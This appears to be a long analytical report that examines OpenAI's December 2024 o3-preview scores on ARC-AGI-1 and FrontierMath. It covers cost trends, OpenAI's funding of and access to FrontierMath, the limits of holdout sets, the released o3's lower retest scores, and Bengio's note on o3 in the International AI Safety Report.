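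Cost also matters more for some uses than for others. An employer deciding whether to automate thousands of routine tasks a day will care a lot about the difference between $5 and $27. For a single valuable task, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software, $4,560 might be cheap. The ARC-AGI-1 score does not show that o3-preview could do such a task, but the high price per puzzle was not enough to rule out every use that might concern a government.

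### Prices since then

Readers can check Chollet's forecast against later results on the same test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI tests, lists scores and costs for models up to February 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* adds results for a newer model from the AI company Anthropic, tested at several levels of reasoning effort.

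| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low-compute run | 75.7% | $27 (estimate) |
| o3-preview, high-compute run | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | about 96% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost fell 390-fold in a year, from the high-compute run to GPT-5.2 Pro, but they add that this largely reflects fewer parallel attempts. The reason for the drop makes no difference to a buyer, but it matters for projecting the trend, because a developer can only stop making a thousand attempts per puzzle once. GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.3 times cheaper than the low-compute run, although it also scored 15 points higher.

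Costs continued to fall. Opus 4.6 cost about a fourteenth as much per puzzle as the low-compute run, and Opus 4.8 at low effort cost about a fortieth as much. Both scored higher than o3-preview did in either run. Opus 4.8 at low effort roughly matched the high-compute score for between a 5,000th and a 50,000th of the cost, depending on which of the three prices is used for o3-preview. Any exact figure for the decline therefore depends partly on ARC Prize's assumption, but the decline is very large at all three prices.

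Two models with their own prices allow a cleaner comparison. In April 2025, The Decoder reported that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents per puzzle, while o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a similar score. OpenAI began selling the two models to developers within weeks of each other, yet their costs differed 220-fold. The cost of o1-pro was therefore a poor guide to the minimum cost of a given score.

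Vahdati and colleagues claim that even the most efficient leading models are still 20 to 40 times more expensive than human effort. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures if human effort costs $5 per puzzle, because Opus 4.6 costs $1.88. For their claim to hold for Opus 4.6, a person would have to cost between five and nine cents per puzzle, which is closer to the "mere cents" of energy that ARC Prize says a person uses than to anyone's wages. Wages are the right comparison for an official interested in jobs, and by that measure the models had become cheaper than people on these puzzles by February 2026 at the latest, fourteen months after the broadcast.

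Chollet's advice to plan ahead was therefore sound, and the expense of the December runs was a poor reason to disregard them. But those who called the model tested in December uneconomical were right. A person was cheaper at every price ARC Prize used, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person.

The fall in price on ARC-AGI-1 does not show how quickly the price of other abilities will fall. Developers had years to work on this type of puzzle, and harder tests have again been expensive to run. R&D World reported that two runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later test made up of interactive games, cost $26,098 and $18,817. Both exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for a single run.

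## The FrontierMath result: a score reported by the test's funder

OpenAI tested o3-preview on FrontierMath itself, using problems it had commissioned and could see beforehand. It published a score of 25.2% and very little about how it obtained that score, whereas ARC Prize published attempt counts, token totals and scores on two sets of puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for an earlier version of the test. Officials who cited the 25.2% were therefore relying on OpenAI's account of its own product much more than those who cited the ARC-AGI-1 score.

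### How OpenAI produced the score

On stage, Chen attributed the score only to "aggressive test-time compute settings", in the words that BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes.

OpenAI's chart seems to have shown two results for o3. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* describes a dark blue bar for a low-compute mode and a light blue bar for a high-compute mode. The 25.2% is the higher of the two. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, put the lower one at 10% or less in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity.

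Glazer did not know what the higher score meant. He thought OpenAI might have combined extreme amounts of compute, tools, majority voting and a scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work on a problem. Second Thoughts assumed the same numbers of attempts for FrontierMath as in the ARC-AGI-1 runs, but OpenAI did not report how many attempts it used for FrontierMath.

In the December results, o3-preview made most of its ARC-AGI-1 gain in the low-compute run. On FrontierMath, however, if Glazer read the chart correctly, the lower setting accounts for at most 8 of the 23 points by which o3-preview beat the earlier record. The other 15 or more depended on settings that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

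The earlier record of 2% is also a poor baseline, because Epoch AI got it by testing other models with its own set-up. The chart had no bar for o1 at the aggressive settings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the way OpenAI ran it.

Results from o3-mini, a smaller model, suggest how much the set-up can affect the score. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI got 11% from o3-mini with its own scaffold. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems. Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the model to perform at the higher level.

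### What 25.2% could be a percentage of

OpenAI did not publish the number of problems either. Epoch AI says OpenAI probably used the version dated 26 November 2024, which has 180 problems. But 25.2% does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 180. Solving 45 would give a score of 25.0%, and solving 46 would give 25.6%.

An average over several runs could explain the fraction. Three runs on 180 problems make 540 answers, and 136 correct would be 25.2%. OpenAI could also have used fewer problems. According to an article on systems-analysis.ru, the original FrontierMath paper analysed a version with 119 problems, and 30 out of 119 is also 25.2%. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has confirmed either explanation, and the second relies on a weak source.

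The jump is large whether the test had 180 problems or 119. With 180, the 95% margin is 6.3 percentage points, which gives a range of 19% to 32%. With 119, the range is 17% to 33%. Both ranges are far above 2%, so a lucky selection of problems cannot explain the result. The uncertainty about the number of problems matters more for anyone who wants to repeat the test, because scores on different selections of problems are not strictly comparable.

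### The funding and who knew about it

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The agreement required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked before it announced the test in November 2024 but did not receive permission in time, and the paper appeared without naming OpenAI as a funder.

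OpenAI gave permission shortly before the o3 broadcast. On 20 December, Epoch AI added a sentence to the fifth version of the paper, which The Decoder quotes: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." A careful reader could see that the company reporting the record had supported the test, but the sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned problems in the set or had their solutions.

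Those facts came out in January 2025, after a contractor who had worked on the problems complained on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, that Epoch AI had kept this information from the contributing mathematicians. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

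Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the institute had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership. He said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

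In a clarification later that month, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them, though not systematically, and had not named the company. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch AI did not name the company, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling some contributors that any AI company was involved.

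The clarification also set out the terms of access:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which formed the core of FrontierMath, and owned all of them.
- OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI could not give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

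These terms gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors. It could run the full test on an unreleased model at any time, with as much compute as it chose, and see which answers were wrong. Other companies had to wait for Epoch AI to test their models.

One mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath said in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that they had suspected from the start that a company was behind the project, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The mathematician drafted an email withdrawing from the work but never sent it, and later thought that staying had been right. The post argues that other contributors might have refused had they known of OpenAI's involvement, because they were worried about AI risk and did not want to help a developer improve its models.

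### A holdout set that did not exist yet

Besiroglu's first reply made the safeguards sound stronger than they were. He wrote that OpenAI had access to much of the data "with the exception of a unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set", and that this set "enables" Epoch AI to verify capabilities independently. A reader would have concluded that the set was ready for use.

The set was not finished. The forum user bruce recorded in *bruce's Shortform* on 19 January that Glazer had corrected the claim. Glazer also wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested the model on the finished set. The Decoder's article on the dispute gives both accounts, summarizing Besiroglu's reply and quoting Glazer.

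The plan for the holdout set, as Epoch AI's staff described it, also changed. Glazer had written that OpenAI would have no prior exposure to the problems, but under the terms in the clarification, OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that such a set was worthless because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to do the same, or even pay the original writers for their solutions.

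Romer identified a real gap, but a holdout set of this kind still has some value. It rules out accidental training on the solutions, and a company that wanted to cheat would have to recruit specialists and trust them to keep quiet. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI did test the released o3 in April 2025 and found a lower score than OpenAI had announced. But the released o3 was a different model from the one behind the December score, so the test could not confirm or refute that score.

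### Training on the answers

The most serious accusation would be that OpenAI trained o3-preview on the solutions. The model could then have recalled answers instead of working them out, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it solves new problems. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to use the materials for training. Outsiders could not inspect a verbal agreement or check that OpenAI had kept to it.

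Glazer believed the score was legitimate. He thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, presumably because it would suffer if anyone found out. Romer answered that this reasoning works in science, where a proven lie ends a career, but not in a market where one firm may end up with nearly all the customers. In such a market, he said, a false claim only has to last until the firm has won. Romer offered no evidence that OpenAI had acted on this motive. Glazer knew the problems far better than Romer did, but he worked for an institute that OpenAI was paying.

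The score is evidence against large-scale memorisation, because a model that had memorised most of the solutions should have solved far more than a quarter of the problems. The timing is also evidence against it if OpenAI used the 26 November version, since that left less than four weeks before the broadcast. But OpenAI may have received earlier batches, and neither argument rules out that a few solutions were in the training data.

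o3-mini also provides some indirect evidence. Glazer obtained the model's written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run and found it extremely long. The model questioned its earlier steps, caught many of its own errors and backtracked until it reached a solution it expressed confidence in. This looks more like solving a problem than remembering an answer, although Glazer had not finished his analysis and o3-mini is a different model from o3-preview.

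### Using the test to steer development

A developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Researchers try many changes to a model and keep those that raise its scores. If they use the same test to choose changes and to report the final score, they will tend to keep changes that happen to suit that test's problems, and the score will overstate how well the model does on other problems.

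*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* describes one way this could have happened. OpenAI might have used a verifier, much like the evaluator model that Chollet suspected, to judge each step of a chain of reasoning. Hard problems with known solutions are scarce and would be very useful for checking whether such a verifier works. The post does not claim that OpenAI did this, but it asks for confirmation that the company used the problems only for a single evaluation.

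One commenter on the post doubted that the access was worth much, because OpenAI could have set aside some of its own problems for this purpose or hired mathematicians to write new ones with little delay. This is a good reply to the fear that FrontierMath sped up OpenAI's research, but it doesn't help interpret the score. Tuning a model on FrontierMath makes its FrontierMath score unfair in a way that tuning it on privately written problems does not.

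Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His statement goes further than the verbal agreement Besiroglu described, which concerned only training. If it is true, it removes both worries for o3-preview, but it is another assurance from the company that reported the score. Marcus, whom Meyer quotes, wanted OpenAI to disclose how far it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when he published his article.

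### Choosing which result to publish

OpenAI also decided whether to publish a score, and which one. If o3-preview had done badly, the company could have left FrontierMath out of the broadcast. ARC Prize, by contrast, reported both ARC-AGI-1 runs.

Luck in picking the best run would have had a limited effect on the score. If OpenAI had ten equally good versions of the model, and their scores on 180 problems varied independently with a standard error of 3.2 points, the best of the ten would score about 5 points above its true level on average. That could raise a score to 25% from 20%, but not from 2%.

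The choice of settings could matter much more. Chen mentioned the score of over 25% but not the lower one in the same chart, which Glazer put at 10% or less. Both may be accurate, but the lower score shows what the model can do with modest resources, while the higher one shows what OpenAI could get out of it with a great deal of effort. Governments have reason to care about the higher score, because a well-funded group might make the same effort, but they need to know how large that effort was.

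A holdout set doesn't stop a developer from choosing generous settings and publishing only the best result. To guard against this, either someone else has to run the test under rules fixed in advance, or the developer has to publish its settings and all its results.

### Later tests on the withheld problems

Epoch AI has since compared how several later OpenAI models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions were withheld from it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists how many problems and solutions OpenAI has. FrontierMath's original problems now form Tiers 1–3, and OpenAI has all 290 of the unpublished problem statements but only 237 of the solutions. Tier 4 is a later, harder set that OpenAI also commissioned. OpenAI has 28 of its 48 unpublished problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20 entirely. Romer's objection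 has less force for Tier 4 because OpenAI did not receive those 20 questions in advance.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* contain the results for two earlier models.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
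| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". This is correct, but the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage that OpenAI gained from having the other 28. Withholding a problem can't make it easier for the developer's model, so the gap must come from chance or from this difference in difficulty. Testing another company's model on both groups would help to settle this, since OpenAI's competitors have access to neither.

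GPT-5.4 Pro's result on Tiers 1–3 goes in the opposite direction. It scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems, as one would expect if access helped. Epoch AI found the difference statistically insignificant. The 95% margin for a difference between two scores *p* and *q*, on *n* and *m* problems, is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*), or about 15 points here. The true gap could therefore be zero or 20 points. A holdout set of 53 problems can reveal blatant cheating but is too small to detect a moderate advantage.

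These comparisons also predate June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), and none of them covers o3-preview. They make it somewhat more believable that OpenAI does not routinely train on the solutions, but no one has run a holdout test on the December score.

### Why it was not a quarter of research mathematics

FrontierMath's difficulty tiers show that o3-preview's score does not mean it could do a quarter of what research mathematicians do. Readers could easily get that impression from The Decoder, which labelled OpenAI's chart as a comparison of accuracy in "mathematical research tasks".

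In December 2024, FrontierMath had three tiers. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, 25% of the problems were olympiad-level (the mathematics olympiads are very difficult contests for school pupils), 50% were of medium difficulty, and 25% were hard problems that would take an expert in the field a few weeks. Epoch AI now calls only Tier 4 research-level, and Tier 4 was not finished until July 2025, so by that classification the December test had no research-level tier.

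Glazer wrote that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers of FrontierMath but probably still struggled with the hardest ones in Tier 3. o3-preview's score of about 25% therefore did not come from Tier 1 alone, although solving every problem in that tier would have been enough to reach it. The best-known warnings about the test's difficulty, from the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, concerned the hardest Tier 3 problems, not the test as a whole.

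Glazer also said that, of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve, about 40% were from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. If o3-preview's correct answers were divided the same way, it solved about 40% of the problems in Tier 1, 25% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. These figures are rough because Glazer's breakdown covered several models and OpenAI never published one for o3-preview.

OpenAI's results for o3-mini do not fit this pattern well. It reported that the model solved more than 28% of Tier 3, slightly below its 32% on the whole test. But in Epoch AI's own run, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* later found higher solve rates on the lower tiers across many models. The general pattern supports the rough figures above, but they may understate o3-preview's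 performance on Tier 3.

Even a correct answer in Tier 3 is not a piece of research, because mathematicians mostly write proofs, which FrontierMath does not ask for. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an International Mathematical Olympiad silver medalist who has helped select contest problems reports finding it surprisingly hard to write creative problems with numerical answers. Such problems tend to reward people who know the standard ideas and calculate accurately. A FrontierMath contributor commented on the post that some problems have answers that are much easier to guess than others, because some writers took the requirement to prevent guessing less seriously.

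The same post shows that even specialists could badly misjudge the score. Its author was alarmed by the 25%, and Glazer, asked about it the next day, expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. By early 2025 both had access to o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score in OpenAI's tests. As far as the author knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem, all of which require proofs. On problems from a Hungarian school competition, it did somewhat worse than the author had at about fifteen.

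This comparison is limited because the author used the ordinary chat version with at most a few tries per problem, and Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's model had reasoned for far longer. The author accepted the point but still could not tell whether a future score of 60% would show that a model had reached the level of a researcher, or only that more of the problems had turned out to be easy for machines. The author chose to wait for each new model and try it on familiar problems, which the public could never do with o3-preview.

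## The released model tested again

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The model scored far lower than o3-preview in results published by the organisations behind the two tests. On 18 April, Epoch AI reported a FrontierMath score of about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced. ARC Prize published its results on 22 April, and the best score it accepted on the semi-private set was 53%, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% for o3-preview.

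### The ARC-AGI test

ARC Prize tested the released o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI launched on the same day. It used 740 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the harder version it had introduced in March. ARC Prize ran each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. OpenAI supplied credits for part of the testing.

| Measure | o3, low effort | o3, medium effort | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
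|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 41% | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| Score on ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | $1.22 | $2.52 | $0.05 | $0.23 |

"Low" meant different things in the two tests. December's low-compute run allowed o3-preview six attempts per puzzle, while low effort limits the released model to a short chain of reasoning. OpenAI then charged $40 per million output tokens for o3, so at $2.52 per puzzle the released model can have written no more than about 63,000 tokens. In its low-compute run, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, even though its puzzles were easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* therefore compared two very different settings when it set o3-preview's 76% beside the released model's 41%.

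At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, which gave a score of 53%. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well short of the earlier 75.7%. Chance does not explain the 22.7-point drop either, because the 95% margin of error is 12.9 points if the two runs are treated as independent.

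Even so, 53% was 21 points above o1's best score, and ARC Prize called o3 at medium effort the strongest publicly available model it had tested. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, so the gain over o1 can't have come entirely from such training, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are on the internet. The released model did not have o3-preview's wide lead over specialised programs. *ARC-AGI-2* lists the ARChitects, the 2024 contest winners, at 56.0% on the same semi-private set.

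The released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which is three or four of the 120 puzzles, and ARC Prize does not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful. In December, Chollet had suggested in ARC Prize's post that o3 might score below 30% on the new test even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The April result is consistent with that forecast but doesn't test it, because he was writing about o3-preview.

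### The missing high-effort score

At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. On the rest it mostly timed out or failed to respond. The 82% lies between o3-preview's two scores, but it covers only the puzzles o3 answered, so it doesn't show that the released model matched o3-preview when given time to think. ARC Prize disclosed the figure but kept it off the leaderboard and asked others not to report it as a result.

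The 37 puzzles were not a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often right, and the puzzles left unanswered tended to be ones that models had also failed at lower effort, so the model was in effect scored mainly on the easier puzzles. This can badly distort a score. At high effort, o4-mini answered only 29 puzzles and got 89% right, which would put it ahead of o3, even though it scored 11 points below o3 at medium effort.

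The run established little because its 82% score covered only 37 puzzles, of which o3 solved about 30. The full score would have been 30% if o3 had failed all the missing puzzles and 93% if it had solved them all. ARC Prize regarded 82% as an upper bound at best and expected wider testing to lower it. It also found that on puzzles o3 solved at both settings, high effort consistently used more tokens than medium effort to reach the same answer.

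### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI confirmed five differences between the two models to ARC Prize:

- The released o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December.
- Customers could not get the level of test-time compute that o3-preview had used.
- OpenAI had included ARC-AGI puzzles in o3-preview's training but had not trained the released model on them directly.
- The released model accepted images, while o3-preview handled only text.
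- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and for use in products.

The Decoder adds that the released model was smaller, a detail missing from ARC Prize's own account.

Because all of this changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed to the drop. Less compute probably explains part of it. But raising o3-preview's attempts from 6 to 1,024 had added only about 12 points, so having fewer attempts seems unlikely to explain the whole 23-point drop. The lack of practice on ARC puzzles may also have contributed.

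Image input gave the released model no obvious advantage on these puzzles. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 their simpler ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid only 5.6% of the time at medium effort, or 29.2% if it could also run Python code. It got 77.1% right when the puzzles were given as text. It is unknown whether OpenAI gave up some skill with text to add image input.

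Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave the company's public explanation. Maity reports in *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* that Zhou said the production model was better optimised for speed and real-world use than the version shown in December, so its results might differ. The changes were meant to make it "more cost efficient" and more useful in general. Gülen (2025) shortened this to "tuned for speed" in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

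The explanation is plausible. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post that o3 and o4-mini typically answered in under a minute. In its high-compute run, o3-preview had averaged 13.8 minutes per semi-private puzzle, longer than most customers would wait for a chat reply. Zhou gave a reason for selling a model that scores lower but did not estimate how much each optimisation had reduced accuracy.

### The FrontierMath test and o3-mini

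Epoch AI tested the released o3 on 290 unpublished FrontierMath problems. It scored about 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance alone cannot explain the gap between this score and OpenAI's 25.2%. TechRepublic reported that o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and that even the older o3-mini outscored o3.

The result agrees with the lower of the two o3 bars in OpenAI's December chart, which was for the low-compute mode and which Glazer had put at 10% or less. The released o3 in Epoch AI's set-up therefore did about as well as o3-preview had done in OpenAI's low-compute mode, though most headlines compared it with the higher bar.

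The change of model may not explain the 15-point gap, because o3-mini had a similar gap without such a change, scoring over 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. OpenAI (2025) called its numbers provisional when it released o3-mini on 31 January. Epoch AI's set-up also lets a model run Python, so access to that tool can't explain the gap.

OpenAI's FrontierMath score was about 2.9 times Epoch AI's for o3-mini and 2.5 times for o3. If OpenAI tested the same o3-mini that it sold, differences in testing alone can produce a gap this large, so the lower FrontierMath score is poor evidence that the released o3 was worse at mathematics than o3-preview. The ARC-AGI drop is much better evidence of a real difference, because ARC Prize ran both tests itself on the same 100 puzzles. But those tests compared each model together with the compute it used, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that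 the underlying models differed.

### Epoch AI's three possible reasons

Epoch AI suggested that such gaps could arise because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems (the 180 from November 2024 rather than the 290 that Epoch used).

Arithmetic can show how much the different problem sets might have affected the scores. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If Epoch AI carried the 180 older problems into the new set unchanged, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, the released o3 would have scored 16% on the older set. Epoch AI had also removed ten problems from the private set and made them public. If those ten also came from the older 180 and o3 could solve them all, its score would rise to 22%, still below 25.2%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives at most 23%, far below 32%.

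The problem set can therefore explain only part of the gap, even on very generous assumptions, provided OpenAI used the 180-problem version. If it used the 119-problem version, the limit would be too loose to rule out the problem set explaining the whole gap.

The roughly 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI could not have lowered the April score by much. Even if o3 had failed every one of them, its 29 correct answers would give it a score of only 12% on the rest.

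The evidence on compute is indirect. Until November 2025, Epoch AI's standard limit appears to have been 100,000 tokens per problem, less than a third of what o3-preview used on an average coloured-grid puzzle in its low-compute run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under one ten times higher. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so at least part of the gain was probably luck.

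Repeated attempts made a bigger difference. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, compared with 29% in a single run. Over 20 runs, o4-mini solved 33% at least once, about twice its score in April. If the released o3 had also doubled its score, it would have reached about 20%. These at-least-once rates are upper limits on what a working system would score. But o4-mini, the weaker model, gained proportionally more than GPT-5, so a rise from 10% to 25% for o3 can't be ruled out.

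Repeated attempts explain the o3-mini result less well, since OpenAI wrote that the model solved those problems on the first attempt. Longer reasoning within each attempt explains it better, and Glazer had found that the model's reasoning in that run was extremely long. A direct test would give the released models far more compute on the same problems, but only Epoch AI and OpenAI can run it because the problems are private.

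The scaffold is the hardest explanation for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI has not published the one it used. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* records that Epoch AI, writing about the o3-mini results, said it lacked "full insight into their methods". The effect of a better scaffold is also hard to separate from that of more compute, since a scaffold often works by giving the model more attempts or more time.

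Later corrections to FrontierMath make the old scores even harder to compare. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five more. Both the December and April scores came from versions that contained such errors. Outsiders can't regrade o3-preview's answers because OpenAI never published them.

### Whether the December claims misled

People who felt misled had good reason. OpenAI announced record scores for a model called o3, Altman told viewers roughly when he expected to release it, and the company then sold a different model under the same name. The text of OpenAI's release post calls o3 its most powerful reasoning model but does not mention ARC-AGI, FrontierMath or the December version. Customers had to learn of the substitution from ARC Prize. Maity concluded that nobody should take benchmark scores at face value, especially from a company with a product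 to sell.

But nobody has shown that any of the December numbers was false. ARC Prize scored the puzzles itself, Chen mentioned aggressive test-time compute, and the FrontierMath chart included the lower bar. TechRepublic concluded that the discrepancy was only a reminder to check version numbers, not necessarily a reason to distrust benchmarks.

The December 2024 scores were also useful to forecasters in a way that the released model's scores were not. A company can use its best internal system long before it sells anything comparable, and a method that is too slow or expensive for customers may become cheap later. Forecasters looking at the next few years of AI should therefore want to know the most that a leading developer can achieve. On ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, that was 87.5%, and the released model's 53% in April 2025 doesn't invalidate that result.

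This defence is weaker for FrontierMath, because OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to score 25.2%. A forecaster could tell that the ability existed inside the company, but not how far it was from ordinary use.

The scores were probably honest, but using the name "o3" for two different models misled people. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI already planned in December to sell a different model. By April it knew the models differed, and a sentence saying so in the release post would have prevented most of the confusion. Without one, an official who had read in January that "o3" scored 87.5% could reasonably assume that the public could now buy that system.

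The released models do not show the limit of what OpenAI could do. OpenAI's release post reported that o3 and o4-mini remained below the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. That finding about the models on sale does not establish what o3-preview could have done in those areas with a thousand attempts at each task. A government assessing the danger from models inside a laboratory would need to know that too.

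## The International AI Safety Report's note on o3

Bengio's two-page note on the o3 scores appears at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, before the key findings. A minister reading from the start would learn about o3 before any of the conclusions the report's experts had worked on for a year.

### A report for governments, not by them

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a report, which the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the report, states that the UK AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat and that neither industry nor government influenced the content. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full report on 29 January 2025.

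Independent experts wrote the report and had full discretion over its content, but government involvement makes it easy to mistake for a government document. The British state owns the copyright, and two ministers wrote a foreword. Governments nominated most of the advisory panel, and some of its members were officials. The British member was a scientific adviser in the science ministry, and the American member worked at the Department of Commerce. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it, any individual contributor, or the chair. It also recommends no specific policies.

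That disclaimer fits the main text better than it fits the note, in which Bengio gives his own opinion in the first person. The front matter does not record whether the advisory panel or the outside reviewers saw the note before publication. The main text had gone through a long review, and *final report of the ipcc of ai*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compared the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An official who quotes the note should attribute it to Bengio, not to 96 experts or 30 countries.

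Because the writers had stopped fifteen days before OpenAI's broadcast, the most advanced OpenAI model in the main text is o1.

### The scores and the chart

Bengio reported that OpenAI had shared early test results for o3, and that these were much stronger than any previous model's on some of the field's hardest tests. A chart shows the scores of notable models from June 2023 to December 2024 on five tests, with o3's lead over the earlier best results shaded: ARC-AGI-1, FrontierMath, AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (real software problems).

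ARC-AGI-1 is the only one of the five benchmarks on which an outside organisation is known to have tested o3-preview. The 25.2% on FrontierMath must have come from OpenAI, because the chart's sources for that benchmark include Epoch AI's paper, which predates o3, and OpenAI's page for the "12 Days" broadcasts. All five scores share one axis, and the caption does not distinguish outside measurements from OpenAI's own.

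The introduction to the International AI Safety Report sets a higher standard for sources than the note on o3 meets. It commits the report to using high-quality sources, and its criteria for quality include a clear description of methods and an open discussion of their limits. ARC Prize's post on o3 came close to meeting these criteria, but OpenAI's broadcast did not.

The chart plots other models by release date but o3 by announcement date, as stated in its caption. The steep rise at the right edge is therefore a comparison between released products and a laboratory demonstration.

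Bengio also wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests. GPQA supports this claim best. o3-preview scored 87.7% on it, while people with a doctorate in the relevant field score about 70%, according to the report's chapter on current capabilities. ARC-AGI-1 can't support the claim because the participants in its largest human study were online workers, not experts in anything related to the puzzles.

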